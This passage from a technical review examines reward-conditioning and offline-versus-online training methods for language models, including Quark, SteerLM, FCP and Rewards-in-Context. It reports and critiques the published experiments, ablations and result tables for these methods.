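Castillo and colleagues therefore replaced the two tokens with a vocabulary of 844 features derived from the internal activity of another language model. Labels mark some of these features as present or absent in the next segment. A separate encoder processes the labels, and the text cannot alter its output. The researchers also spliced together segments of training text so that the context would predict less of what followed. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model was about as steerable as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a comparable open model, and much more robust to adversarial prompts. It was trained on less than 5% as many tokens. A smaller version outperformed an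 ordinary decoder of the same size, trained with the same recipe.

These features describe a passage's topic or style, and none is a reward. The results suggest that training can make a label hard to override. Whether a reward label would be as hard to override probably depends on how much it reveals about the text.

### A direct comparison with PPO

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared offline conditioning with PPO on an 8-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA. The comparison tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones.

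The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 instructions and responses, and trained a reward model of the same size on two public sets of human preferences. They then used the reward model to score a fixed set of about 100,000 responses, and rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The filtered model was trained on the responses that scored above zero, RWR used $\beta = 5$, and the conditioned model was trained with each score written as a number before the response. The PPO model used only the prompts from this set and generated its own responses.

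GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 test prompts for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column gives the computing time in hours on a single A100 chip.

| Method | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | not listed |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| RWR | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Reward conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
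| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditioning and PPO each scored higher on one set of prompts, and the 0.04 difference between their averages is too small to mean much. Human raters also rated the two equally. They judged richness of content, clarity and friendliness, but not whether the answers were true, so a model could score well by writing fuller answers. In one of the published examples, the RWR model answered a question about automation and jobs with just "Technological progress", while conditioning and PPO each gave at least a full paragraph.

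Conditioning used 9% of PPO's computing time. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the time PPO spends generating 100,000 responses and to chips sitting idle while models wait for each other's output. They had not fully optimised their PPO system, so a better one would narrow the gap. The comparison also excludes the work people and models did to write the fixed responses.

As in the pretraining experiment, conditioning did much better than the other offline methods, but those methods again used settings that only weakly favoured high-scoring responses. With $\beta = 5$, a response 2.5 standard deviations above the mean gets only 2.7 times the weight of one 2.5 standard deviations below it. Filtering kept every response above the average. The conditioned model was prompted with a score of 5.0 at test time, although most training responses scored between −2.5 and 2.5. A fairer comparison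 would use a model trained on only the top few per cent of responses.

The model also worked when prompted with a reward of 5.0, even though that number was very rare or missing among the labels in its data. Given 5.0, the model answered a question about time management with practical advice. Given 0.0, it only asked what the user needed to do, and given −5.0, it replied with an unrelated programming task. Hu and colleagues do not report the reward their model obtained at each requested value, so the good answers at 5.0 may be no better than the best ones in the data.

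### Where the fixed responses came from

Two versions of this study describe the data differently. In the first, *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the fine-tuned model generated 33,300 of the responses, and the other two-thirds came from the datasets used for supervised and reward-model training. In the revised version, all of the responses came from those datasets. The GPT-4 scores are identical in both versions, so it is unclear which dataset produced them. The computing time for each offline method is exactly 25 hours lower in the revision, presumably because it no longer includes generating the 33,300 responses.

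On either account, most of the responses were not the model's own. The supervised data included sets of public instructions and answers, along with text from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a stronger model. The preference data contained replies from other AI assistants. This matters because conditioning copies whichever source earns the best labels. Suppose a fraction $\lambda$ of the data consists of the model's own samples, which earn the top label at rate $\alpha_{\text{own}}$, while the rest earn it at rate $\alpha_{\text{other}}$. Among the top-labelled records, the model's own samples make up

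$$\frac{\lambda\,\alpha_{\text{own}}}{\lambda\,\alpha_{\text{own}} + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha_{\text{other}}}.$$

If a third of the data came from the model itself, and 5% of its samples and 20% of the other responses received the best label (both rates are invented), the model would have produced 11% of the responses with that label.

PPO had to find good responses by trial and error among the model's own samples. A tie with PPO therefore shows that imitating good text from other sources can improve a model about as much as PPO's search does. If all the responses had come from the model itself, a tie would have supported the stronger claim that one round of reweighting could replace PPO's repeated sampling.

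Scoring was also easier for the reward model in the offline setting, because some of the fixed responses, along with human judgments of them, were in its training set. During PPO it scored new text, on which its errors are likely to be larger.

But access to good text can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised baseline had trained on much of the same material and scored 6.45, and filtering had the same high-scoring responses and scored 6.05. Either the reward token or the extreme request at test time helped the model separate good text from average text, but this experiment doesn't show which.

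### SteerLM and Chain of Hindsight

SteerLM, another method from 2023, replaces the single reward with several ratings, such as quality, helpfulness and humour. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), researchers train a model to predict these ratings, use it to annotate a dataset of responses, and then train a language model to produce each response given its ratings. The paper's experiments used Llama 2 70B as the language model and an RLHF model as a baseline.

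The SteerLM responses in *HelpSteer* all came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations from an open-source community. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) points out that the original method drew on several existing datasets. The method also offered one optional stage of sampling from the trained model afterwards. As in the NVIDIA experiment, a good result for SteerLM in a comparison with RLHF therefore partly reflects the quality of the responses in the existing datasets.

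Training on other people's text can also move a model away from its usual output. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* compared its own implementation of SteerLM on dialogue with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, and with a method that conditions on written feedback from GPT-3.5. The models trained with the other two methods stayed fairly close to the supervised model they started from. The SteerLM model moved far from it, and its text had a very large perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned the text very low probability.

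Ordinary maximum-likelihood training does not test whether the model's responses have the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0, described in *HelpSteer2* (2024), addresses this by sampling several responses to each prompt from the trained model and using a KL loss to move the model towards the ideal distribution for those ratings. That distribution comes from the same application of Bayes' rule as in ordinary reward conditioning. Because the correction needs new samples from the trained model, SteerLM 2.0 is no longer fully offline.

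*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) puts a worse and a better response to the same prompt into one training sequence and labels each with a phrase that rates it, so the model can learn from the contrast between the responses as well as from the labels.

### Reward weighting on a model's own conversations

In the offline stage of *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, all responses come from the starting model, so this stage can test what a model can learn from its own fixed samples. The same is true of a newer method in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which needs no reward token.

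Their method multiplies the log-likelihood of each conversation by its reward. To justify this, they write the average reward of the trained model $\pi$ as an average over data from the behaviour policy $\mu$, with each reward multiplied by the ratio $u = \pi/\mu$. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r(x,y)\log\pi(y \mid x)] + C,$$

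where the rewards are non-negative and $C$ does not depend on $\pi$. The two sides are equal when $\pi = \mu$, so any change that raises the right-hand side above its starting value also raises the true average reward. The bound gets looser as the model moves away from its data.

The ideal result is closely related to reward conditioning. For single responses, the right-hand side is largest when

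$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

If $r$ is the probability that a response succeeds, this is the same distribution that conditioning on success produces. As with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a reward token could therefore be useful only if it lets users request other reward levels or helps a finite network learn from complete failures, which have zero weight here.

A second variant standardises the rewards within each task, much as GRPO does, so conversations with below-average rewards get negative weights. The inequality then no longer holds, and Mukherjee and colleagues can only bound the error.

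*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, a version of the paper with a different title, gives the detailed results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted 500 tasks from each of six benchmarks, three times per task, in short conversations with a scripted user, and GPT-4o scored the conversations. The standardised variant had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments. On ARC, a set of science questions, it reached 80% when the model wrote out its reasoning, compared with 70% for supervised training on only the best conversations and 38% for the original model. Without written reasoning, training on the best conversations reached 80% and the standardised variant 78%, with standard errors of about three points.

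The accuracy gains probably overstate how much the model learned. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy with written reasoning rose from 28% to 70%, but GPT-4o rated the original model slightly higher for correctness, at 6.57 out of 10 against 6.42 after training. The two measures probably disagree because the original model often gave the right answer but not in the required form. The overall reward, which was the training target, fell from 5.87 to 5.59 on MMLU. With written reasoning, it also fell on two of the other five benchmarks.

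Mukherjee and colleagues compared their method with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but not with reward tokens, PPO or GRPO. They argue that PPO and GRPO are not standard baselines for this task and require token-level reward models. But GRPO does not require a token-level reward model when it uses one score per response, as is common in mathematics training.

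## How does the Quark loop work, and which of its parts matter?

Quark runs reward conditioning in a loop. In each round, the model being trained writes new responses under the best label, and those responses join the data for the next round. Lu and colleagues started from GPT-2's own samples, whereas most of the fixed-data experiments used text from people or stronger models, so Quark is a better test of what a model can gain from its own output. They also ran ablations, changing one part of the method at a time. Toxicity was highest in the runs that changed where the new responses came from.

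### One round, step by step

Quark needs a pretrained model $p_0$, a set of training prompts and a reward function. It trains a copy of the model, $p_\theta$, and keeps $p_0$ unchanged as a reference.

1. The original model answers every training prompt once, without a reward token, and the reward function scores the answers. These records form the first data pool.
2. Quark sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into $K$ quantiles, which are groups of equal size. Every record in group $k$ gets the reward token $r_k$, so $r_K$ marks the best group.
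3. The copy trains on the labelled pool for a fixed number of updates. Each example comes from a group picked at random, so all the labels appear about equally often.
4. The copy answers every prompt again, this time with $r_K$ in front. The reward function scores the new answers and they join the pool. Nothing leaves the pool, and the next round starts at step 2.

Step 3 maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^k}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)\right],$$

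where $\mathcal{D}^k$ is the group with label $r_k$. The first term is ordinary reward conditioning, and the second is the exact per-token KL penalty. There is no value function and no clipping, so Quark has fewer settings to tune than PPO.

For their toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters, on 85,000 prompts with $K = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. They ran 8,000 updates of 128 examples each, with 16 rounds of sampling, or one every 500 updates. If each round covers all the prompts, as the published algorithm specifies, the model generates about 1.4 million responses. Training draws only about a million examples, so it uses each response less than once on average.

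### How the labels shift as the pool grows

Because the labels are relative, the cut-off for the top label, $r_5$, rises as better responses arrive, so the same token stands for better text in later rounds. Suppose the first pool has 1,000 responses and the best 200 score above 0.95. The next 1,000 are better, and 600 of them score above 0.95. The pool now has 2,000 responses, 800 of them above the old cut-off, but only 400 fit in the top fifth. The other 400 get $r_4$, including some that were labeled $r_5$ a round earlier.

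Because old responses stay in the pool, the top label can also become less selective. If every new batch scored higher than everything before it, then after four rounds of sampling the pool would hold five equal batches, and $r_5$ would cover exactly the newest one. Conditioning on $r_5$ would then reproduce that whole batch instead of favoring its best samples. Real batches overlap, so some selection continues, but the old samples weaken it. A larger $K$ counteracts this by making the top group smaller. In the ablations, more quantiles lowered toxicity but made the text slightly less fluent.

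In the same imaginary pool, $r_1$ covers exactly the original model's samples, good and bad alike. As better text is added, more of the original model's ordinary responses fall into the bottom group, which may partly explain why toxicity fell during training for every reward token, even the worst.

Sorting across all prompts also leaves some of them without a top-label example. The first pool contains one response per prompt, so four prompts in five have none. After 16 rounds each prompt has 17 responses, but if each response to a hard prompt had a 5% chance of reaching the top fifth, 42% of such prompts would still have none. For prompts without a top-label example, the model has to generalise from other prompts. This probably works well for toxicity, since polite wording looks much the same whatever the subject. It would work less well for mathematics, where knowing the right answer to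 one problem helps little with the next. GRPO avoids this difficulty by comparing only responses to the same prompt.

Quantiles also suit fine-grained rewards better than pass-or-fail ones. A toxicity classifier gives nearly every response a different score, so sorting separates better responses from worse ones. With a pass-or-fail verifier, many responses tie. If 2% of the pool is correct, the top fifth would contain nine wrong answers for every correct one. Labelling each response as pass or fail avoids this problem.

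### What the KL penalty does

We can work out the penalty's effect on the ideal model. At some point in a response, let $q(v)$ be the frequency with which token $v$ comes next among the records with a given label. The model's best choice $p$ maximises

$$\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) \;-\; \beta\sum_v p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p(v)},$$

and the solution is

$$p(v) = \frac{q(v) + \beta\,p_0(v)}{1+\beta}.$$

So the penalty mixes some of the original model back in at every token, with a share of 4.8% when $\beta = 0.05$. If the original model gave a word a probability of 40% at some point in the text, and the top-label records never used that word there, the trained model would still give it 1.9%.

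A share this small should make little difference, and the experiment found little. The average maximum toxicity (explained below) was 0.194 with the penalty and 0.192 without it. Perplexity was 12.72 with the penalty and 13.29 without it, so the penalty made the text slightly more fluent. Raising $\beta$ made the text more fluent and slightly more toxic, as the formula predicts.

Lu and colleagues also tried approximating the penalty from only the sampled tokens, as is common in RL. Perplexity rose to 13.86, so the text was less fluent than with no penalty. They suspect the approximation adds noise. The exact calculation adds little computation in this setting because both models already produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

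### Results on toxicity, sentiment and repetition

The toxicity test used 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations from language models. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt. The average maximum toxicity is the toxicity score of the most toxic continuation for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Lu and colleagues also tested the models on story-writing prompts, a kind of text the models had not been trained on.

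| Measure | GPT-2 large | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average maximum toxicity | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| Average maximum toxicity, story prompts | 0.572 | 0.234 | 0.193 |

Quark improves on PPO by much less than either improves on the original model. The PPO figures come from Lu and colleagues' own implementation. They also depend on the Perspective API, the classifier that supplied the training reward, so a model could score better on this test by exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

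As a partial check, human raters compared pairs of continuations for 100 prompts from each collection. On RealToxicityPrompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. Quark only tied with PPO on these prompts, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found it less toxic than every other method. On story prompts, raters judged Quark less toxic more often than PPO, by 15% to 8%. They also preferred Quark's fluency, by 28% to 18% on RealToxicityPrompts.

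The sentiment experiment trained GPT-2 large to continue web text in a positive tone. From neutral prompts, Quark raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 95%, and PPO raised it to 94%. From negative prompts, which the original model almost never continued positively, Quark reached 47% and PPO 43%. Training for negative text instead gave similar results, with Quark again slightly ahead.

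To reduce repetition, Lu and colleagues used a reward formula that gives text a lower score when word sequences recur. They applied Quark to the smallest GPT-2, after ordinary training on Wikipedia, with $K = 8$. They generated half of the new samples with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, because greedy text is more repetitive and gives the pool a wider range of scores. On a diversity scale from 0 to 1, Quark raised greedy text from 0.04 to 0.35. Unlikelihood training, a loss that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, reached 0.61, and the two methods together reached 0.67.

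The human ratings followed the same order. On a five-point scale for overall quality, raters gave Quark 2.77, unlikelihood training 3.00, the combination 3.87 and the real Wikipedia text 4.07. If a goal can be written as a loss on individual tokens, that loss may well work better than a score for the whole response, but here adding the whole-response score improved quality further.

### What the ablations show

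The next table compares five versions of the toxicity run on a validation set. Diversity here is the number of distinct two-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Source of new responses | Labels in training | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, top token | All | 0.194 | 3.5% | 12.72 | 0.79 |
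| Current model, random token | All | 0.286 | 10.9% | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 18.3% | 12.53 | 0.78 |
| Current model, top token | Best only | 0.115 | 1.4% | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Current model, no token | Best only | 0.263 | 14.6% | 14.19 | 0.73 |

The run with random reward tokens was online, since the current model supplied its data, but its average maximum toxicity was barely better than that of the run that sampled from the original model. Bayes' rule predicts this. When the quantiles are equal in size, random tokens match the token frequencies in the pool, so an ideal model generates text with the same distribution as the pool. Refreshing the data from the current model therefore helps mainly when sampling is conditioned on high-reward tokens.

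Training on only the best quantile lowered toxicity further, to 0.115, but diversity almost halved and perplexity rose by more than two-thirds. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting to the top responses. The best-only run also trained on about five times as many top-label examples in the same number of updates, because only a fifth of the examples carry the top label when all five labels are used. A shorter best-only run might have kept more diversity but reduced toxicity less.

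Keeping all the labels also lets users ask the finished model for toxic text. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the low-reward tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them inside the model) before release. Users could then no longer ask for those quantiles, though the model might still produce toxic text in other ways.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Both best-only runs trained on the top quantile of the model's own samples, and one of them also put the same reward token before every prompt. A token that never changes carries no information, so ideally the two runs should behave alike. But the average maximum toxicity was 0.115 with the token and 0.263 without it. Lu and colleagues don't discuss this comparison. Some other difference between the runs may be responsible, or results may vary a lot from run to run, which is impossible to judge because the table has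 no error bars. Either way, these two rows are weak evidence about how reward conditioning compares with repeated filtering.

With the number of updates held fixed, sampling in more rounds also led to lower toxicity and more diverse text, while perplexity first fell and then rose. The main run used 16 rounds, the most Lu and colleagues tried, so toxicity might have kept falling with more. However, each extra round also enlarged the pool, so a run with 16 rounds had both fresher data and several times as many responses as a run with one or two. Lu and colleagues attribute the early fall in perplexity to the larger pool, which made overfitting less likely.

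### Is this a fair test of offline against online?

The closest comparison between offline and online data is between sampling from the original model, which gave 0.291, and sampling from the current model with the top token, which gave 0.194. Both runs used the same prompts, reward and number of labels, and all their responses came from GPT-2 or a model trained from it. If the first run followed the normal schedule, it also received about 1.4 million responses and was equivalent to training on a large offline dataset delivered in instalments, because the behaviour policy never changed.

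Offline data, sampled only from the original model, accounts for about 70% of the fall in average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.194, and for nearly the same fraction of the fall in the share of prompts with a toxic continuation. These fractions are approximate because the original model's figures come from the test set and the others from the validation set. Online sampling accounts for the rest, which still matters in practice because it cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 18.3% to 3.5%.

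A lack of good examples can't easily explain the remaining gap. GPT-2 wrote 25 harmless continuations in a row for nearly half the test prompts. The least toxic fifth of its responses should therefore contain almost no toxic text, and a model that copied that fifth exactly would seldom produce any. The offline run still produced toxic text for 18% of prompts, so the model had learned the top label imperfectly.

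Sampling with the top token could correct such errors. When the model writes something toxic under $r_5$, the classifier gives it a low score and the response enters the pool with a low label. The next round then trains on a mistake the model tends to make, which samples from the original model would contain only by chance. The run with random tokens fits this explanation, since a fifth of its samples used $r_5$ and it produced toxic text for fewer prompts than the offline run (10.9% against 18.3%). This is an inference from three numbers, though, and no experiment in the paper tests it directly.

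The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the offline run, because Lu and colleagues tuned $K$, $\beta$ and the sampling frequency for Quark as a whole and report no separate search for the version with a fixed sampler. The choice of $K$ is especially important because, with $K = 5$, the offline model can be conditioned only on the best 20% of the original model's text, while an online model can be conditioned on the best 20% of text that is already better. In the ideal case where each round keeps the top fifth of the one before, three rounds would reach the best 0.8% of the original distribution.

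Offline training could target the same level by using finer labels. The best 0.8% of 1.4 million responses is about 11,000 examples, which may be enough for a simple property such as politeness. The ablation therefore shows that a better sampler helps when the labels are equally coarse, but not whether one large dataset with finer labels would have done as well.

The experiment was an easy case in other ways too. The model was small, its texts were short, and the desired behaviour was already common. The classifier also gave every response a graded score, so the model could learn from the best fifth of the pool even when all the responses were bad. These results don't show whether the loop would work for a large model on long reasoning problems, where most attempts fail and a verifier marks each one only as right or wrong. In that case a prompt might go through all 16 rounds without a correct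 response.

Lu and colleagues released their code and trained models for all three tasks, so other groups can rerun the experiments. The toxicity scores are harder to replicate exactly because they come from the version of the Perspective API that Google hosted between January and May 2022.

### Later methods built on Quark

Two extensions appeared in November 2023. Both have authors in common with Quark, so neither is an independent replication.

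*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used the loop to improve the explanations that a small model, T5-large (0.7 billion parameters), writes before it answers a question. Its method, MaRio, rewards plausibility, support for the correct answer, lack of repetition and a correct final answer. Each property has its own set of reward tokens, with two for answer correctness and five for each of the others. The first pool included explanations from GPT-3, a much larger model, so the paper's results don't isolate what the small model gained from its own samples.

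The paper is useful because it puts conditioning and filtering in the same kind of loop. The filtering version also repeatedly generates new responses with the current model, but it trains without reward tokens and keeps only the responses that pass a threshold on every reward. The table gives the average of the four measures on a scale from 0 to 100. The separate-token column uses the variant of MaRio that trains on all the rewards from the start.

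| Dataset | Supervised training on GPT-3's explanations | Repeated filtering on all four rewards | Quark with one combined reward | Quark with separate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 58.66 | 60.34 | 59.75 | 60.94 |
| QuaRel | 75.50 | 75.74 | 76.71 | 78.35 |
| OpenBookQA | 66.79 | 63.28 | 66.54 | 68.64 |
| NumerSense | 66.18 | 65.68 | 67.69 | 69.95 |
| QASC | 64.54 | 63.38 | 63.60 | 66.41 |

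Using separate reward tokens for each property gave the best result on every dataset. Quark with a single combined reward did worse than supervised training on two datasets. Ramnath and colleagues also ran a simpler filter that kept every response with a correct answer. It beat single-reward Quark on OpenBookQA and NumerSense and scored less than a point lower on the other three datasets. Most of the advantage over filtering therefore seems to come from labeling each property separately, rather than from the use of a reward token. A combined score gives the same label to a plausible but repetitive explanation and to a clean but implausible one, and a filter that requires every property to pass discards both. The filtering runs also had no KL penalty, so the two approaches differed in more than the tokens.

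The loop was sensitive to a weak reward. When Ramnath and colleagues rewarded factual correctness, as judged by another language model, T5 began to repeat safe statements, such as that the snow leopard is a cat. When they added a reward for varied wording, the model wrote incomplete explanations instead.

In *STEER*, Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) wanted GPT-2 large to rewrite any text in one of 11 styles, such as Shakespeare or song lyrics. Their starting model could only paraphrase, so its own samples would have contained too few good rewrites to learn from. To build the first pool, they used two other models to adjust the paraphraser's word probabilities as it wrote. A model trained on the target style raised the probability of words typical of that style, and a model trained on the source style lowered the probability of words typical of the source. They kept the 200,000 best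 rewrites for each style.

Quark then ran offline on this pool before switching to online rounds. The final model scored 34.3 out of 100 on a combined measure of style, fluency and preserved meaning, which was also the training reward. GPT-3, which is 226 times as large, scored 14.7 with ten examples of the target style in its prompt. When Hallinan and colleagues switched to other scoring models, the final model still scored higher, with 29.4 against 11.1 for GPT-3's best setting.

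Separate reward tokens helped here as well. After 15,000 updates, a model with one token each for style, fluency and meaning scored 27.4, compared with 19.9 for a model with a single token for their product. A first pool of 200,000 rewrites per style worked better than one of 100,000 or 400,000. Hallinan and colleagues suggest that the smaller pool lacked variety and the larger one included too many poor rewrites. They don't report a run that stops after the offline stage, so it is unclear how much of the final score came from the online rounds.

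## How much do new rounds of sampling add, and how often are they needed?

In one study that tested the same conditional model before and after its online stage, the new rounds produced about 85% of the total gain on mathematics and about half of the total gain on general reasoning. Experiments with another training method suggest that a model needs fresh samples from time to time, but not after every update. It is less clear why fresh samples help so much, since a perfect learner with a fully consistent scorer would need only one round.

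### Training on written feedback, offline and then online

The study is *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, by Luo, Liu and colleagues at Sea AI Lab and four universities. Their feedback-conditional policy (FCP) has a sentence or two of written feedback in its input, where other methods have a reward token. For mathematics, the offline stage has three steps:

1. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes eight answers to each problem. The researchers drop the problem if all eight are right or all eight are wrong. Otherwise they keep one right answer and one wrong one.
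2. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes a short review of each answer and gives it a score from 0 to 10.
3. The model trains by maximum likelihood to produce each answer, given the problem and the review that the answer received.

The researchers then use the scores to pick out a pool of favourable reviews for the online stage. Each online round goes as follows:

1. For each of 2,048 problems, the training program draws a favourable review from the pool, and the model writes four answers with that review in its input.
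2. GPT-5-nano reviews the new answers.
3. The model makes four updates on these answers, each now paired with the review it actually received.

If the requested review was "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion" but the answer is wrong, the answer becomes a training example of what follows a critical review. Quark corrects its labels in much the same way, but it keeps every old response in its data pool, while FCP trains only on the latest round.

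Dropping the old answers lets improvements build on each other. If the model learned each round perfectly and always requested the same review $c^+$, the model after the next round would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x, c^+)\,P(c^+ \mid x, y).$$

Each round therefore multiplies a response's probability by its chance of earning the review, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the first round raised the approval rate from 14% to 25%, and a second would raise it to 41%.

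This works only if the same response can earn different verdicts, because with a fully consistent reviewer an ideal model succeeds every time after one round, as explained earlier. Grading is nearly this consistent for mathematics problems with known answers. So if later rounds help a lot on mathematics, they are probably correcting what the model failed to learn in the first round.

### What FCP gained from the online rounds

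The table gives average accuracy in per cent, over five tests for mathematics and three for general reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Offline FCP | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Offline rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| GRPO from the original model | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
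| Offline FCP, then online rounds | 38.7 | 47.8 |

On mathematics, the offline stage added 1.8 points and the online rounds added another 9.9. On general reasoning, the offline stage added 4.8 points and the online rounds added another 4.3, and the offline stage alone came within half a point of GRPO.

The offline gain on mathematics was small even though the model had clearly learned to use the reviews. On MATH500, a test of 500 problems, the original model solved 63.8%. An FCP model, apparently the offline one, solved 68.5% when its input contained a fully positive review and only 17.1% when it contained a fully negative one. It makes sense that conditioning lowered accuracy much more than it raised it, because a model can write a wrong answer to any problem, but a positive review in the input doesn't make a difficult calculation easier.

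The lead over GRPO on mathematics is too small to be meaningful. Two of the five tests are past exams from the AIME, an American school competition, with 30 problems each, so one more solved problem on either would move the average by 0.67 points. The gain from the online rounds is much more reliable, since the average still rises from 44.4 to 53.7 without the two AIME exams.

However, the 9.9-point difference can't be attributed to refreshing the sampler alone, because the online stage also gave the model more training and more reviewed answers. Lu and colleagues compared Quark with a run that kept sampling from the original model, but the FCP study has no such run. Much of the data for one already existed, because the offline stage trained on only two of the eight answers to each problem.

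Luo and colleagues call these pilot experiments. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model, and one small model, GPT-5-nano, supplied all the feedback. They present FCP as needing no verifier, but GPT-5-nano's prompt included the correct answer to each problem, and the offline stage used correctness to choose its examples. The GRPO runs used GPT-5-nano's 0–10 scores as their reward, so both methods had the same source of feedback. FCP tied with GRPO in this setup, but GRPO might have performed differently if its reward had been a strict check of the final answer.

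The method also worked with reviews that GPT-5-nano wrote in the style of an ordinary user, such as "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow." When both stages used these reviews, a smaller-scale version of the run averaged 32.8 on mathematics, compared with 35.3 with professional-style reviews. But the method was sensitive to which favourable reviews the model received as requests, and requests for short answers made training unstable.

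Results also depend on how the reviews are used in training. Critique fine-tuning trains a model to write the review given the answer, which is the reverse of FCP. A model trained this way on the same brief reviews scored 9.1 on mathematics, far below the original model.

### Using new rounds to fill gaps in the data

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used online rounds to find responses that score well on several rewards at once. Rewards often conflict; for example, the most harmless reply to a risky question may be unhelpful. The goal was therefore to get close to the Pareto front, the set of results where no reward can rise without another falling.

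In the offline stage, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on existing text, including HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 prompts with assistant replies. Separate reward models scored each reply for qualities such as harmlessness and helpfulness. The researchers rescaled every reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and wrote the numbers after the prompt. Most replies had middling scores, and very few scored high on two rewards at once.

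The online stage targets this gap. The model answers 20,000 randomly chosen prompts. Each request asks for the maximum score on every reward except one, which is set to a random value. The maximum is around four standard deviations above the mean. If scores followed a normal distribution, about five of the 160,000 offline replies would reach that level on a single reward, and almost certainly none would reach it on two independent ones. The requests therefore exceed nearly all the offline data, and the model's answers will usually fall short of them. As in FCP, each answer is then labeled with the scores it actually earned.

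Before training on the new responses, Yang and colleagues discard any that fall below a threshold on every reward, for example the 70th percentile. With two independent rewards, this filter would remove 49% of ordinary responses. They keep a response that scores very high on one reward and poorly on the other, because it may lie near the Pareto front. The model then trains for 4,000 updates on the remaining responses, mixed with some of the original data that passed the same filter.

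The online rounds improved the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, and also between human preference and faithfulness in summaries of Reddit posts. Yang and colleagues show the improvement only as curves, so its size is hard to compare with FCP's. Filtering the new samples helped only slightly, and mixing in the original data made no clear difference, so most of the gain came from the new scored samples themselves.

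Offline training took 54 GPU-hours, and each online round added almost 50 more, so two rounds nearly tripled the total. (PPO took 1,477 hours to train five models with different weightings of the two rewards.) Yang and colleagues skipped the online stage for their other pairs of rewards because they considered the offline results good enough.

As with FCP, no control run had the same amount of extra offline training. The online stage also changed the source of the replies from other systems or people to the model itself. The reward models that labelled the training data also scored the final test, so part of the improvement could come from exploiting their mistakes.

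### How fresh do the samples need to be?

FCP's main result on mathematics used four updates per batch of samples. With one update per batch, the average was 35.3 instead of 38.7, so somewhat older data seemed to work better.

This reading is open to doubt because the slower-refreshing run also drew answers to 2,048 problems at a time instead of 512. Luo and colleagues don't say whether the two runs made the same total number of updates. If they had the same number of sampling steps, the slower-refreshing run made four times as many updates. A third run, which made one update per batch of only 256 problems, reached 37.7, recovering most of the difference without any delay. In the main run, even the last of the four updates used answers that the model had written only three updates earlier. The safest conclusion is that a delay of three updates does no visible harm.

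The choice still affected the main comparison with GRPO. With one update per batch of 512 problems, FCP would have scored three points below GRPO on mathematics instead of matching it. On general reasoning, FCP used one update per batch of 256 and still matched the best GRPO run.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of delays in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses and is not reward conditioning, but their setup makes the delay easy to control. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generates responses while another trains, and the training program sends the new weights to the first copy after every $s$ updates. Training is fully online when $s$ is 1, offline when the first copy never receives new weights, and semi-online in between.

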